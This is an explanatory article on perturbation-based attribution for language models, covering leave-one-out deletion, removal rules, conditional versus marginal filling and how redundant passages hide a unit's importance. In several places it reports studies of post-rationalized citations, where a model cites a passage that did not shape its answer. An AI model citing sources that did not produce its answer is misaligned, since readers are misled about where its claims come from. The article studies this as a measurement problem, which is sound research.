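# Perturbation-based attribution in NLP and its instability when inputs are redundant

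## What perturbation-based attribution measures

Perturbation-based attribution estimates how much each part of a text mattered to a particular output of a language model. These methods remove part of the input, run the model again on the rest, and measure how much the output changes. A part gets a high score if removing it changes the output a lot. This works well enough when each part of the input contributes something different. It works less well when the input repeats information, because the model can use one copy of a fact when another is removed, and the output then barely changes.

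The need for such scores is clearest in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system fetches passages and a language model answers from them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five retrieved passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article on Ledger that mentions the role. Khan and Bhuyan then appended four words of that answer to passage 4, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and ran the model again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited passage 4, even though the Ledger article was still in place. Readers therefore can't rely on the citation to tell them which passage the answer came from. The perturbation approach is to delete the passages one at a time and measure how much the probability of "Heath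 Ledger" falls each time.

### From removals to scores

A *unit* is any part of the input that receives a score, such as a token (a word or piece of a word, the smallest item a model reads), a sentence or a whole passage. Parts of the model can also be units. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored vector dimensions and hidden units as well as words, and called the method representation erasure. In the Joker case the natural units are the five passages, while *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences. Removing a unit can mean deleting its text or replacing it with a placeholder, and this choice also affects the results.

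The *value function* v(S) is the model's output measure for the original answer when only the units in the set S remain. It takes its full value when all five passages are kept, and when S is empty the model sees only the question. The model does not write a new answer for each S. Instead, a single forward pass (one run of the model over an input) gives the probability of the original answer given the shortened input. An *attribution score* is the number that a method computes for a unit from these values. The simplest score is the drop in v when only that unit is removed.

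Three output measures are in common use. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. Products shrink quickly: ten tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.11. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the log-probability, which is 0 for a certain answer and increasingly negative for unlikely ones. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), compare the probability of the answer with the probability of anything else. They are 0 at p = 0.5 and run without limit in both directions. The same fall of 0.09 in probability looks quite different on the other two scales (with natural logarithms):

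| Probability before and after removal | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.55 to 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 to 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |

For single deletions from the same full input, the choice of scale changes the size of the scores but not their order, since all three measures rise and fall together. When a method averages over many deletions, the order can change too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the drop in log-probability when they remove one sentence at a time. They use log-odds when they fit a linear model to many removals, because such a model suits an unbounded quantity better than one confined between 0 and 1.

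### Cause, support and mechanism

"Which passage did the answer come from?" can mean at least three things. One is which passage supports the answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this *corroborative* attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. It compares only the text of the answer with the text of the source, so the supporting sources would be the same if a different model had written the same sentence. Perturbation scores measure *contributive* attribution, which looks for the sources that caused the model to produce the answer. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training documents, where the comparison is with a model trained without the document in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the term to text in the prompt, where the comparison only requires rerunning the model.

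Support and causal influence can each occur without the other. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the sentence caused the statement, but no passage supports it. The opposite case is harder to notice. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital from what it learned in training, then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document did not affect the answer. They call this post-rationalization, and reserve "faithful" for a citation whose document both supports the statement and causally affects it.

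Estimates of how often citations fail this way vary with the model and the test. Wallat and colleagues reported up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan used a smaller model, a different counting rule and a control run, and found that between 9% and 15% of citations on three Wikipedia-based question sets followed the planted words. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) chose a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original number has answered from memory. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. A separate model trained to judge whether one text implies another did no better than chance at identifying those claims.

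Deletion did only a little better on the same claims. Removing passages one at a time separated memory-based claims from passage-based ones with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Abbas and colleagues think this is because deletion withdraws support for every candidate answer at once, whereas a false value forces the model to choose. If the evidence is redundant, the model can still produce the same value from another passage or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source it originally used. A deletion score therefore measures how much the probability of the answer depends on a unit, given everything else that remains. It approximates where the answer came from only when nothing else could have supplied it.

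The result also depends on which part of the answer is measured. When Abbas and colleagues removed all the passages and compared the model's probabilities over a whole sentence, the mean AUROC was about 0.7. It was 0.79 when they compared only the token that carried the disputed value.

The remaining reading concerns mechanism, meaning which internal computation produced the output. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied this with activation patching, which copies intermediate results from one run of a model into another. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, swapped the results of individual components between the two runs, and measured how much the model's preference for starting a citation changed. Corrupting one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) removed more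 than 60% of the citation behaviour, though no component could restore it alone. They argue that faithfulness cannot be established from inputs and outputs. That is surely right about the route a fact takes through the network, but rerunning the model without a passage does give evidence about whether the answer depends on that passage.

Two other families of scores use the model's internals, and people often read them as answers to the contributive question. Attention weights are the proportions in which an attention head mixes information from earlier tokens. A single forward pass produces them, but Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the weights alone ignore the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight may have little effect. Gradient scores measure the slope of the output under a tiny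 change to a token's vector. That slope can be near zero where the output has levelled off, even if removing the token would lower the output. Perturbation measures the effect of an actual removal and needs only the model's inputs and output probabilities. However, it requires extra forward passes, and the shortened inputs may look unlike anything in the model's training data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) add in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that removing features one at a time assumes they are independent.

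### Two small examples

Inputs of two units show how much depends on that assumption. Let v be 1 when the model is certain of the answer and 0 when it assigns the answer zero probability.

In the redundant case, passages A and A′ both state that Heath Ledger played the Joker, so either is enough to identify the actor. In the complementary case, the question is where the actor who played the Joker was born. Passage A names Ledger and passage B gives his birthplace as Perth, so the model needs both.

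| Units kept | Redundant pair: A and A′ | Complementary pair: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| A′ only, or B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the full input, v is 1 in both cases, but the middle rows differ. The expression v(both) − v(first alone) − v(second alone) + v(neither) summarizes the difference. It is −1 for the redundant pair, +1 for the complementary pair, and 0 for two units whose effects add up.

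The definitions extend to larger groups. Units are *redundant* for a given output if, with the rest of the input in place, v keeps its full value while at least one of them remains and falls when the last is removed. Units are *complementary* if v reaches its full value only when all of them are present. In practice, v takes values between 0 and 1, and pairs often mix redundancy and complementarity. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed supporting passages for questions that require combining two documents, and found that removing both did far more harm than removing either one. If a pair were purely complementary, removing the second passage would do no further harm, so the model must have been able to make partial progress on some of these questions with one passage.

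The zeros in the top row are also an idealization. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could produce the disputed value with no passages at all for 220 of 425 claims. In those cases, the model's memory acts as another copy of the fact, which deleting text from the prompt cannot remove. But a model that can recall a value does not necessarily rely on it, and for 191 of those 220 claims the model still followed the edited passage.

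### What counts as redundant, and where it occurs

Redundancy in this sense depends on the model and the output, and similar wording is only a clue to it. Verbatim copies are the simplest case, followed by paraphrases. Passages that share only some facts may be redundant for one question and complementary for another. Work that compares the texts themselves uses these terms slightly differently. *MemRefine* (2026), a method for compressing the stored memories of AI agents, treats two entries as complementary when each contains something the other lacks, whether or not any output needs both.

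Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested how models respond to these forms of repetition. They asked about invented events, so the models could not answer from memory, and a stronger model had confirmed that each original document was enough to answer from. Given one document, Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of questions correctly. Five verbatim copies gave 72.1% and five paraphrases 71.6%, much as the redundant example would predict. Five separate documents from different genres, such as a news report and a blog post, gave 87.8%. Each of the five contained enough information for the same answer, but on average they were not interchangeable for the model, so a similarity check that classified them as duplicates would have been wrong.

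An exact copy can also affect a model's output. Jain and Vedam found that duplicating a passage usually left the answer unchanged but shifted the model's stated confidence. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports that when models answered without step-by-step reasoning, repeating the entire prompt improved performance on 47 of 70 tests and reduced it on none. Each token in such a model can draw only on the tokens before it, so a second copy lets each part of the prompt draw on all the rest.

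Repetition is common in real model inputs. System prompts repeat instructions, and long conversations return to facts from earlier turns. Agents that save notes between sessions accumulate duplicates unless something removes them, a problem that *AIM* (2026), a design for shared agent memory, aims to address. Retrieval systems often cut documents into overlapping chunks, and *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) describes how this puts large stretches of the same text into several passages.

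The amount of redundancy depends on the kind of document. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) broke passages into single facts and counted how many also appeared in another passage of the same collection. The share was 63.2% for company financial reports, 49.7% for patents and 25.1% for the US legal code, compared with 1.4% for the Wikipedia text behind HotpotQA, a standard question-answering benchmark. HotpotQA therefore barely tests how an attribution method handles repeated facts.

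### Two meanings of "unstable"

People who call attribution scores unstable may mean either of two problems. In one, a small change to the input changes the scores but not the output. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by duplicating, paraphrasing or reordering parts of a prompt, keeping only the cases in which the output stays the same, and counting any change in the scores as instability of the explanation.

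That verdict is sometimes too harsh. Suppose the input contains only A, and someone adds the copy A′. The answer does not change, but A is no longer necessary for it, so a score meant to measure necessity should fall. Reordering the passages is a fairer test, though even then the model may have switched from one copy to the other. Whether a change in the score is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

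The other problem is that two runs of the same method on the same input can disagree. This affects methods that sample removals at random. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) shows it with KernelSHAP, which estimates a unit's average effect over many removals. Two runs on one Yelp review, differing only in the random seed, gave the same words different scores. The problem is worse for longer texts, which need more samples for a reliable estimate. Worledge and colleagues group both problems under consistency, but the remedies have little in common. Drawing more samples brings repeated runs into agreement, though it requires more forward passes, but it does not stop scores from changing when a second copy is added to the prompt. Deleting one unit at a time involves no sampling, so with a deterministic model it gives identical scores on every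 run, but adding a second copy can still change those scores.

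## Ways to take a word or passage out of the input

Computing v(S) means running the model on part of an input, which most machine-learning models cannot do. For example, a credit model that takes ten numbers needs all ten. Language models accept text of varying length, so a researcher can delete a word, but must still choose what, if anything, to put in its place. This choice is the removal rule, and it can change v(S) for every S except the full input.

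Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods can be described by three choices: how to remove units, which output to measure, and how to condense the measurements into a score for each unit. The options for each choice can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. The first two choices define v, and the third turns v into attribution scores, for example by removing each unit alone or averaging over many subsets.

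Covert and colleagues also require that a removal rule make the output depend only on the units that remain. Blurring part of a photograph fails this requirement because large shapes such as mountains stay visible. Swapping a word for a synonym would fail in the same way.

### The rules applied to one sentence

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier trained on film reviews gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Removing the second comma should hardly change that probability.

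| Removal rule | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | It's also, clearly, great fun. |
| Deletion | It's also, clearly great fun. |
| Mask token | It's also, clearly (mask token) great fun. |
| Zero vector | The original sentence, with a vector of zeros in place of the second comma's vector |
| Attention mask | The original sentence, with the other tokens unable to draw on the second comma |
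| Sampled substitute | It's also, clearly a great fun. |
| Average over substitutes | One complete sentence per run, with a different candidate in the gap each time |

Deletion shortens the input and moves every later token forward. A mask token keeps the positions but marks the gap. BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, was trained to fill gaps marked this way, so it and its relatives encountered the token in training. "Zeroing" can mean two things. Some researchers set the token's vector to zero, while Kim and colleagues tested a version that replaces the token with entry number zero in the vocabulary. In BERT that entry is the padding token, which normally fills out short inputs and whose vector is not necessarily zero. Replacing the comma with padding lowered the probability from 0.979 to 0.890.

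Substitution keeps the sentence complete, but a single sample can give almost any score. If the language model proposes "a", the probability is 0.977 and the comma scores 0.002. If it proposes "not", the probability is 0.457 and the comma scores 0.522. Input marginalisation, the method Kim and colleagues proposed, therefore averages over all the candidates, weighting each by how likely BERT considers it in that position:

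v(all units except i) = Σ P(w | the other units) × f(the other units with w in position i)

Here f is the classifier's probability for the original label and the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. BERT gave "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" 0.002. If the comma itself took all the remaining weight, the average would be 0.978 and the comma would score about 0.001, compared with 0.089 under padding. (Kim and colleagues then convert both probabilities to log-odds.)

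The full sum over BERT's vocabulary needs 30,522 runs of the classifier for each score, while deletion needs one. Kim and colleagues kept only candidate replacements to which BERT gave a probability above 0.00001. This left 791 per position on average, and the resulting scores correlated almost perfectly with those from the full sum.

### When the shortened input is strange

The drop of 0.089 for a comma probably comes more from the padding token than from the comma. Padding rarely if ever appears in the middle of a sentence during training, so the input is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data the model learned from. Models tend to be less confident on such inputs. The change in output therefore combines the effect of losing information with the effect of unusual text. Kim and colleagues saw this in words that human annotators had marked as neutral in sentiment, which had an average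 score of 0.175 when replaced with padding and 0.053 under input marginalisation.

Strange inputs can also change a model's output too little. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this with *input reduction*, which removes the least important word, recalculates the importance scores and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. They gave a reading-comprehension model a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model correctly chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to just "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

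The Tesla example is typical of SQuAD, where the average question shrank to 2.27 words. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.50 words. Unlike the models, people did much worse on the reduced SQuAD questions, with their score falling from 80.6 to 31.7. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained the models further to be uncertain on reduced inputs, the average SQuAD question shrank only to 4.97 words, and accuracy on normal questions barely changed.

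Overconfidence may not fully explain the SQuAD results, because the paragraph was left intact while words were removed from the question. If the paragraph contains only one phrase that looks like an answer, the question is partly redundant for the model. Either way, a small drop in confidence after removing a word does not show that the word was irrelevant to the question's meaning. The importance scores were also unstable. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the lowest-ranked word was removed.

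In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object instead that training never determined how the model should respond to the replacement. They accept that, for one fixed model, the replacement caused the change in output. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with the mask token. Each score is the output for the word minus the output for a mask token on its own, which is the same for every word. No training example determined that second output, so it depends on the random starting weights and the training settings. But people who read the scores expect them to reflect what the model learned from data.

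To compare removal rules, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, keeping the selection the same for every rule, and used the fall in accuracy to judge how strange the inputs were. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and the attention mask. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did, and with RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did. Kim and colleagues had left the mask token out of their comparison because it doesn't appear in classifier training, but its use in the models' earlier gap-filling training apparently matters more.

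Averaging over substitutes produces the most natural sentences, but it was regularly more than ten points worse than the best rule. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the inputs are, because when most of a sentence is missing, a fluent replacement can add a new claim, as "not" did above, and cause a wrong classification without looking odd.

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete inputs. They added a second copy of every training example with most of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. The resulting models kept up to 22.9 points more accuracy when tokens were removed, and the differences between removal rules almost vanished. Accuracy on full inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the tokens whose removal did the most harm. Removing those tokens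 cut the confidence of ordinary models by 55.8 points and that of the retrained models by 31.6. Some of that gap is probably due to the strangeness effect disappearing. But the retrained models had also learned to answer from fragments by using whichever copy of a fact is left, so the two sets of scores come from models that work differently.

These results date from 2018 to 2021 and cover models that choose a label or mark a span of text. They show that the problem exists, but not how large it is in current generative models. Most of those models were never trained with a mask token, so deletion is the natural way to remove part of the input. Its side effects depend on what is deleted. Deleting one word may make a sentence ungrammatical, while deleting one of five retrieved passages still leaves an ordinary prompt.

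### When the substitute is the removed word

Input marginalisation avoids strange sentences by filling the gap with likely words. Often the likeliest word is the one just removed. Let q be the probability that the language model gives to the original word, p the classifier's output with that word in place, and m its average output over all the other candidates. The score in probability is then

p − [qp + (1 − q)m] = (1 − q)(p − m)

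The factor p − m measures how much the classifier depends on the word, while 1 − q measures only how hard the word is to guess. When q is close to 1, the score is close to zero even if the classifier depends heavily on the word.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) removed single tokens from examples in three datasets and measured how often BERT's first choice for the gap was the original token. The rate was 49% for film reviews of about 20 tokens, 60% for SNLI sentence pairs of about 24, and 65% for MultiRC, a reading test with about 299 tokens per example. When BERT restored the original, it gave that token a probability of 0.81 to 0.86 on average. BERT's ten likeliest candidates together held 81%, 90% and 92% of the probability, respectively, so most of the vocabulary has almost no weight in the average over candidates.

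One SNLI example contains the phrase "hot air balloons". BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997 and "air" 0.9877, and both words received attribution scores near zero. The scores stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights, which they did three times. The scores therefore reflect how predictable the words are and carry almost no information about the classifier.

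Pham and colleagues derive an upper limit of 0.19 on a word's score from the figure of 0.81. The limit holds for differences in probability but not for the log-odds that input marginalisation uses. If p is 0.9999, m is 0 and q is 0.81, the log-odds fall from 9.2 to about 1.4, which is a large score. But the score still shrinks severely when q is as high as it was for "hot".

Repeated information raises q, because each copy helps to predict the others. Suppose that, of the two Joker passages A and A′, the model reads only A and cannot answer from memory. Deleting Ledger's name from A removes the answer, so A gets full credit. If a language model fills the gap instead, it can copy the name from A′, which restores the answer and leaves A with almost no credit. Deletion therefore hides the importance of A only if the model can use A′, whereas realistic substitution hides it either way.

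Kim and colleagues had evidence that their method worked better than padding. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens one after another and tracked the probability of the original label, which should fall quickly if the scores are right. But they used BERT to choose the replacements, as the method itself does. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result, then added plain deletion both as a scoring method and as a way of running the test. The table gives the area under the probability curve for SST-2, where lower is better:

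| How the test removes tokens | Scores from input marginalisation | Scores from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| BERT substitutes | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method does better on the test that removes words the same way it does. On four other measures, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation was better. Two of these involve retraining the classifier after removal, and the only significant difference among six comparisons favoured deletion. Another measures how well the attribution scores match words that people had highlighted. In MultiRC, deletion recovered 29% of the highlighted tokens and input marginalisation recovered 6%. This is weak evidence by itself because people and classifiers may rely on different words, but the formula predicts such low recall for long, repetitive text.

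Realistic substitutes may still help when many tokens are removed at once. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 points across the three datasets, so substitutes had little to correct. Deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does when it fits a simple model to many random removals, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Replacing the tokens LIME deleted with BERT's top predictions consistently improved results on the retraining measures but did not improve agreement with people.

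### Conditional and marginal filling

The same problem appears in a longer-running dispute about data in tables, where deletion is rarely an option. *Conditional filling* draws the missing values from cases that match the values still present. Input marginalisation does this with words. *Marginal filling* draws them from the data as a whole, ignoring what is present. With x_S for the values kept and X for a random case from the data, the two definitions are:

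- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a two-feature case that shows the difference, and it fits the two Joker passages. Let each feature be 1 if its passage names Ledger and 0 if it does not. The passages always agree, and both are 1 in half of all cases. The model outputs the value of the first feature and never reads the second. For an input where both are 1, v takes these values:

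| Units kept | Conditional filling | Marginal filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Conditional and marginal filling give different outputs in the third row. Under conditional filling, the second passage is enough to restore the first, so the output stays at 1. Removing either passage alone therefore doesn't change the output, and leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, even though the model reads the first. The Shapley value, which averages a unit's contribution over every order of adding the units, gives each passage 1/4, so the unread passage gets half the credit. Under marginal filling, both methods give 1/2 to the first passage and 0 to the second.

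Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal filling is right because an explanation should show what happens when someone sets an input by hand, and setting one input does not alter the others, however closely they are related in the world. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same fault with conditional filling in a model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of ten measurements, but conditional filling also gave scores to the other seven. They warn that in a check for discrimination, this could make a model seem to use a protected attribute that it does not use. They prefer to take missing values from one chosen reference input. The mask-token rule does this with a row of mask tokens as the reference, although Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to pick the right reference.

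Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional filling. Marginal filling combines values that never occur together, such as one passage that names Ledger and a supposed copy that does not, and the model's behaviour on such inputs may be arbitrary. Marginal filling can also hide a model's dependence on a feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original in 98.5% of cases, presumably because other features carry much of the same information as sex. The score for sex dropped to zero under marginal filling, while conditional filling gave similar explanations for the two networks.

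In both camps' examples, the calculations are correct and the questions differ.

Marginal filling shows which inputs the model's computation uses, while conditional filling shows which information its predictions depend on, even if the model gets that information from a correlated input. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore has reason to use conditional filling. Someone asking whether an answer came from A or from its copy A′ needs marginal filling, because conditional filling treats the two as interchangeable even when the model uses them differently.

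Conditional filling is difficult with long texts because almost any long prompt is unique, so no other case in the data matches it. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value in an input is unique in the data, the method gives all the features equal scores. Matching cases therefore have to come from a language model, and the scores then depend on that model as well as the classifier. When Kim and colleagues trained their language model, BERT, further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier had not changed.

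### Fixed or regenerated answers

A classifier picks from a predefined list of labels, so v(S) can always refer to the same label, but a generative model may write a different answer after each removal. The definition of v used so far keeps the original answer fixed, as Ferrando and colleagues do when they measure how much a removal lowers the probability of the token that the model produced from the full input. The alternative is to let the model write a new answer and compare it with the original.

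Regeneration shows what the model would write without the passage. With the article on Ledger removed, it might still name him, name Joaquin Phoenix or decline to answer. A fall in the probability of "Heath Ledger" does not distinguish the last two. But comparing the generated answers can miss smaller effects. If removing a passage lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.95 to 0.60, a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same answer and the passage scores zero. If the model samples its tokens at random, the answer can change between runs even when nothing is removed. Regeneration also needs a forward pass for each new token and a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing.

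The probability of the original answer after a removal is a graded score, but it depends on the answer's exact wording. If removing a passage makes the model more likely to write "The role went to Heath Ledger" than "Heath Ledger played the Joker", the original sentence becomes less probable even though the claim is the same.

The fixed answer also adds its own redundancy, because its early tokens help predict the later ones. Suppose the model gives "Heath" a probability of 0.90 and then "Ledger" 0.99 when the passage is present. Without the passage, "Heath" falls to 0.20, but "Ledger" is still 0.98 because "Heath" comes just before it. The log-probability falls by 1.50 on the first name and by 0.01 on the surname. Averaging over every token of a long answer would dilute the effect further, which may be why Abbas and colleagues got clearer results from the one token that carried the disputed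 value.

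## Removing one unit at a time and why it misses substitutes

The simplest way to turn v into attribution scores is to remove one unit, record the change in output, put the unit back and repeat with the next. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used this method to study neural NLP models in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They deleted words and set vector dimensions and hidden units to zero.

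### Representation erasure

Li and colleagues start from the network's loss on an example, S = −log P(correct label). The loss is 0 if the network is certain of the correct label, and it grows as the probability of that label shrinks. They then erase a dimension d, or a word, and compute the loss again. The importance of d is the relative change in loss, averaged over a set E of examples:

I(d) = (1/|E|) Σ [S(e without d) − S(e)] / S(e)

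(Li and colleagues print the difference the other way round, but a score computed that way could never exceed 1, and the scores they report go up to 104.)

This score differs from a plain fall in v in two ways. It is based on the correct label rather than the network's own answer, so it measures how much a unit helps the network be right. It also divides by the original loss, which makes scores very large when the network was already confident. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.90 gives a score of 104, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 gives 0.30, although the two falls are about the same size.

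For whole words, Li and colleagues compared three recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. The first was a plain recurrent network. The second was an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the summary keeps and forgets, and the third was a two-way LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. They trained all three to rate film-review sentences on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Each word's score is an average over the test sentences that contain it.

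| | Plain recurrent network | One-way LSTM | Two-way LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.3% | 50.1% | 52.6% |
| "masterpiece" | 3.3 | 32 | 104 |
| "greatest" | 0.7 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| "worst" | 1.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| "hated" | 4.3 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| "disaster" | 0.02 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The two LSTMs usually react more strongly than the plain network to the removal of a sentiment word, and Li and colleagues think this is due to the LSTMs' gates. In their examples, the LSTMs also gave weight to an exclamation mark that the plain network ignored. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because a more accurate network tends to have a lower loss, and dividing by a lower loss raises the score even if the fall in probability is the same.

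A negative score means the network does better without the word. The lowest possible score is −1, when erasing the word removes the loss entirely. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", "revelatory" scored −0.90 for the two-way LSTM, meaning that erasing it cut the loss by 90%. If the network had originally given the correct label a probability of 0.10, erasing the word would have raised that probability to 0.79.

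Li and colleagues used these scores for error analysis and found a few patterns among the words that most hurt the network's predictions. Some were sentiment words that described the plot instead of the film's quality. Context reversed the meaning of others, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The network also made errors on statements about things that were not the case ("i should be enjoying this") and on concessions, such as praise for one performance in an otherwise flat film. A developer can use such a list to find constructions that a network has not learned to handle.

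### The formula for passages in a prompt

The version now in use for language models is simpler. If N is the full set of units, the leave-one-out score of unit i is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

It explains the model's original answer to a single input, whether or not that answer is correct, without averaging over examples. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines v as the log-probability of the answer, while *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability itself. Both remove units by deleting them.

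The formula compares the full input only with inputs that lack a single unit. It never uses v for smaller sets, which are needed to tell whether one unit can substitute for another. In the Joker example, if A is the only passage that names Heath Ledger, its score is v(A) − v(nothing) = 1 − 0 = 1. If A′ is also present, A scores v(A and A′) − v(A′) = 1 − 1 = 0, and A′ scores 0 for the same reason, even though removing both lowers v by 1.

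The table adds the birthplace question, which the model can answer only with both the actor's name from A and his birthplace from B. The last row has two copies of the name and one passage with the birthplace.

| Passages in the input | Leave-one-out scores | Sum of the scores | Effect of removing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, A′ | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, A′, B | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

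For two units, the gap between the sum of the scores and the joint effect is

[v(both) − v(second)] + [v(both) − v(first)] − [v(both) − v(neither)] = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

The right-hand side is the expression that distinguished the two examples earlier. It is −1 for the redundant pair, so the scores sum to less than the joint effect, and +1 for the complementary pair, so they sum to more. The scores sum to the joint effect only when the expression is 0.

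A matching sum does not guarantee sensible scores. In the last row of the table the sum is right, but B gets all the credit and the two passages that name the actor get none. A reader would conclude that the model's answer did not depend on information about who played the Joker. A and A′ get the same score as a passage on an unrelated subject, so a score of 0 can mean that a unit is irrelevant or that something else can replace it. Adding a harmless duplicate is enough to move a passage that caused the answer from the first row to the second.

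### Saturation and substitution

A score can also shrink because of *saturation*, which occurs when the output has little room left to rise. Suppose the log-odds of the answer are −2 without any passage and each copy of the fact adds 4. The probabilities for zero, one and two copies are then 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998. Although both copies add equally to the log-odds, the second raises the probability by only 0.117.

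In true *substitution*, the second copy adds nothing while the first is present. For example, the model might use only the strongest copy, so that the log-odds are 2 with either one copy or two. The table shows the score of A in each case.

| Output measure | A is the only copy | Two copies, effects add up | Two copies, only the strongest counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.762 | 0.117 | 0 |
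| Log-probability | 2.00 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Relative change in loss | 15.8 | 50.3 | 0 |

Under saturation, the result depends on the scale. The score loses most of its value in probability and log-probability but stays at 4 in log-odds. The relative measure of Li and colleagues triples, because the second copy has made the original loss tiny. Under substitution, the score is 0 on every scale because the removal doesn't change v.

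Computing the scores in log-odds tests for saturation without running the model again. If the scores recover, the problem was saturation. The test becomes unreliable when the predicted probability is close to 1. A drop from 0.99999 to 0.9999, for example, lowers the log-odds by 2.3 even though it may reflect only a slight change in wording.

Real models probably fall between these two cases. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues found that five verbatim copies of a document gave about the same accuracy as one. This is closer to substitution, though accuracy can stay level while the probability of the answer rises. Copies can also differ in strength. Suppose the model uses only the strongest copy, and A adds 4 to the log-odds while A′ adds 3. Removing A then lowers the log-odds by 1, and removing A′ leaves them unchanged, so A scores 1 and A′ scores 0. A's score is the difference between its contribution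 and that of the next-strongest copy, which can be small however much A contributes.

### Spare dimensions in word vectors

Li and colleagues found a different kind of redundancy when they erased dimensions of word vectors. They used 50-dimensional vectors from GloVe, a method that bases each word's vector on the words that occur near it. They trained small networks to predict eight properties of a word from its vector, including its part of speech, whether it is part of a name, its sentiment and how common it is.

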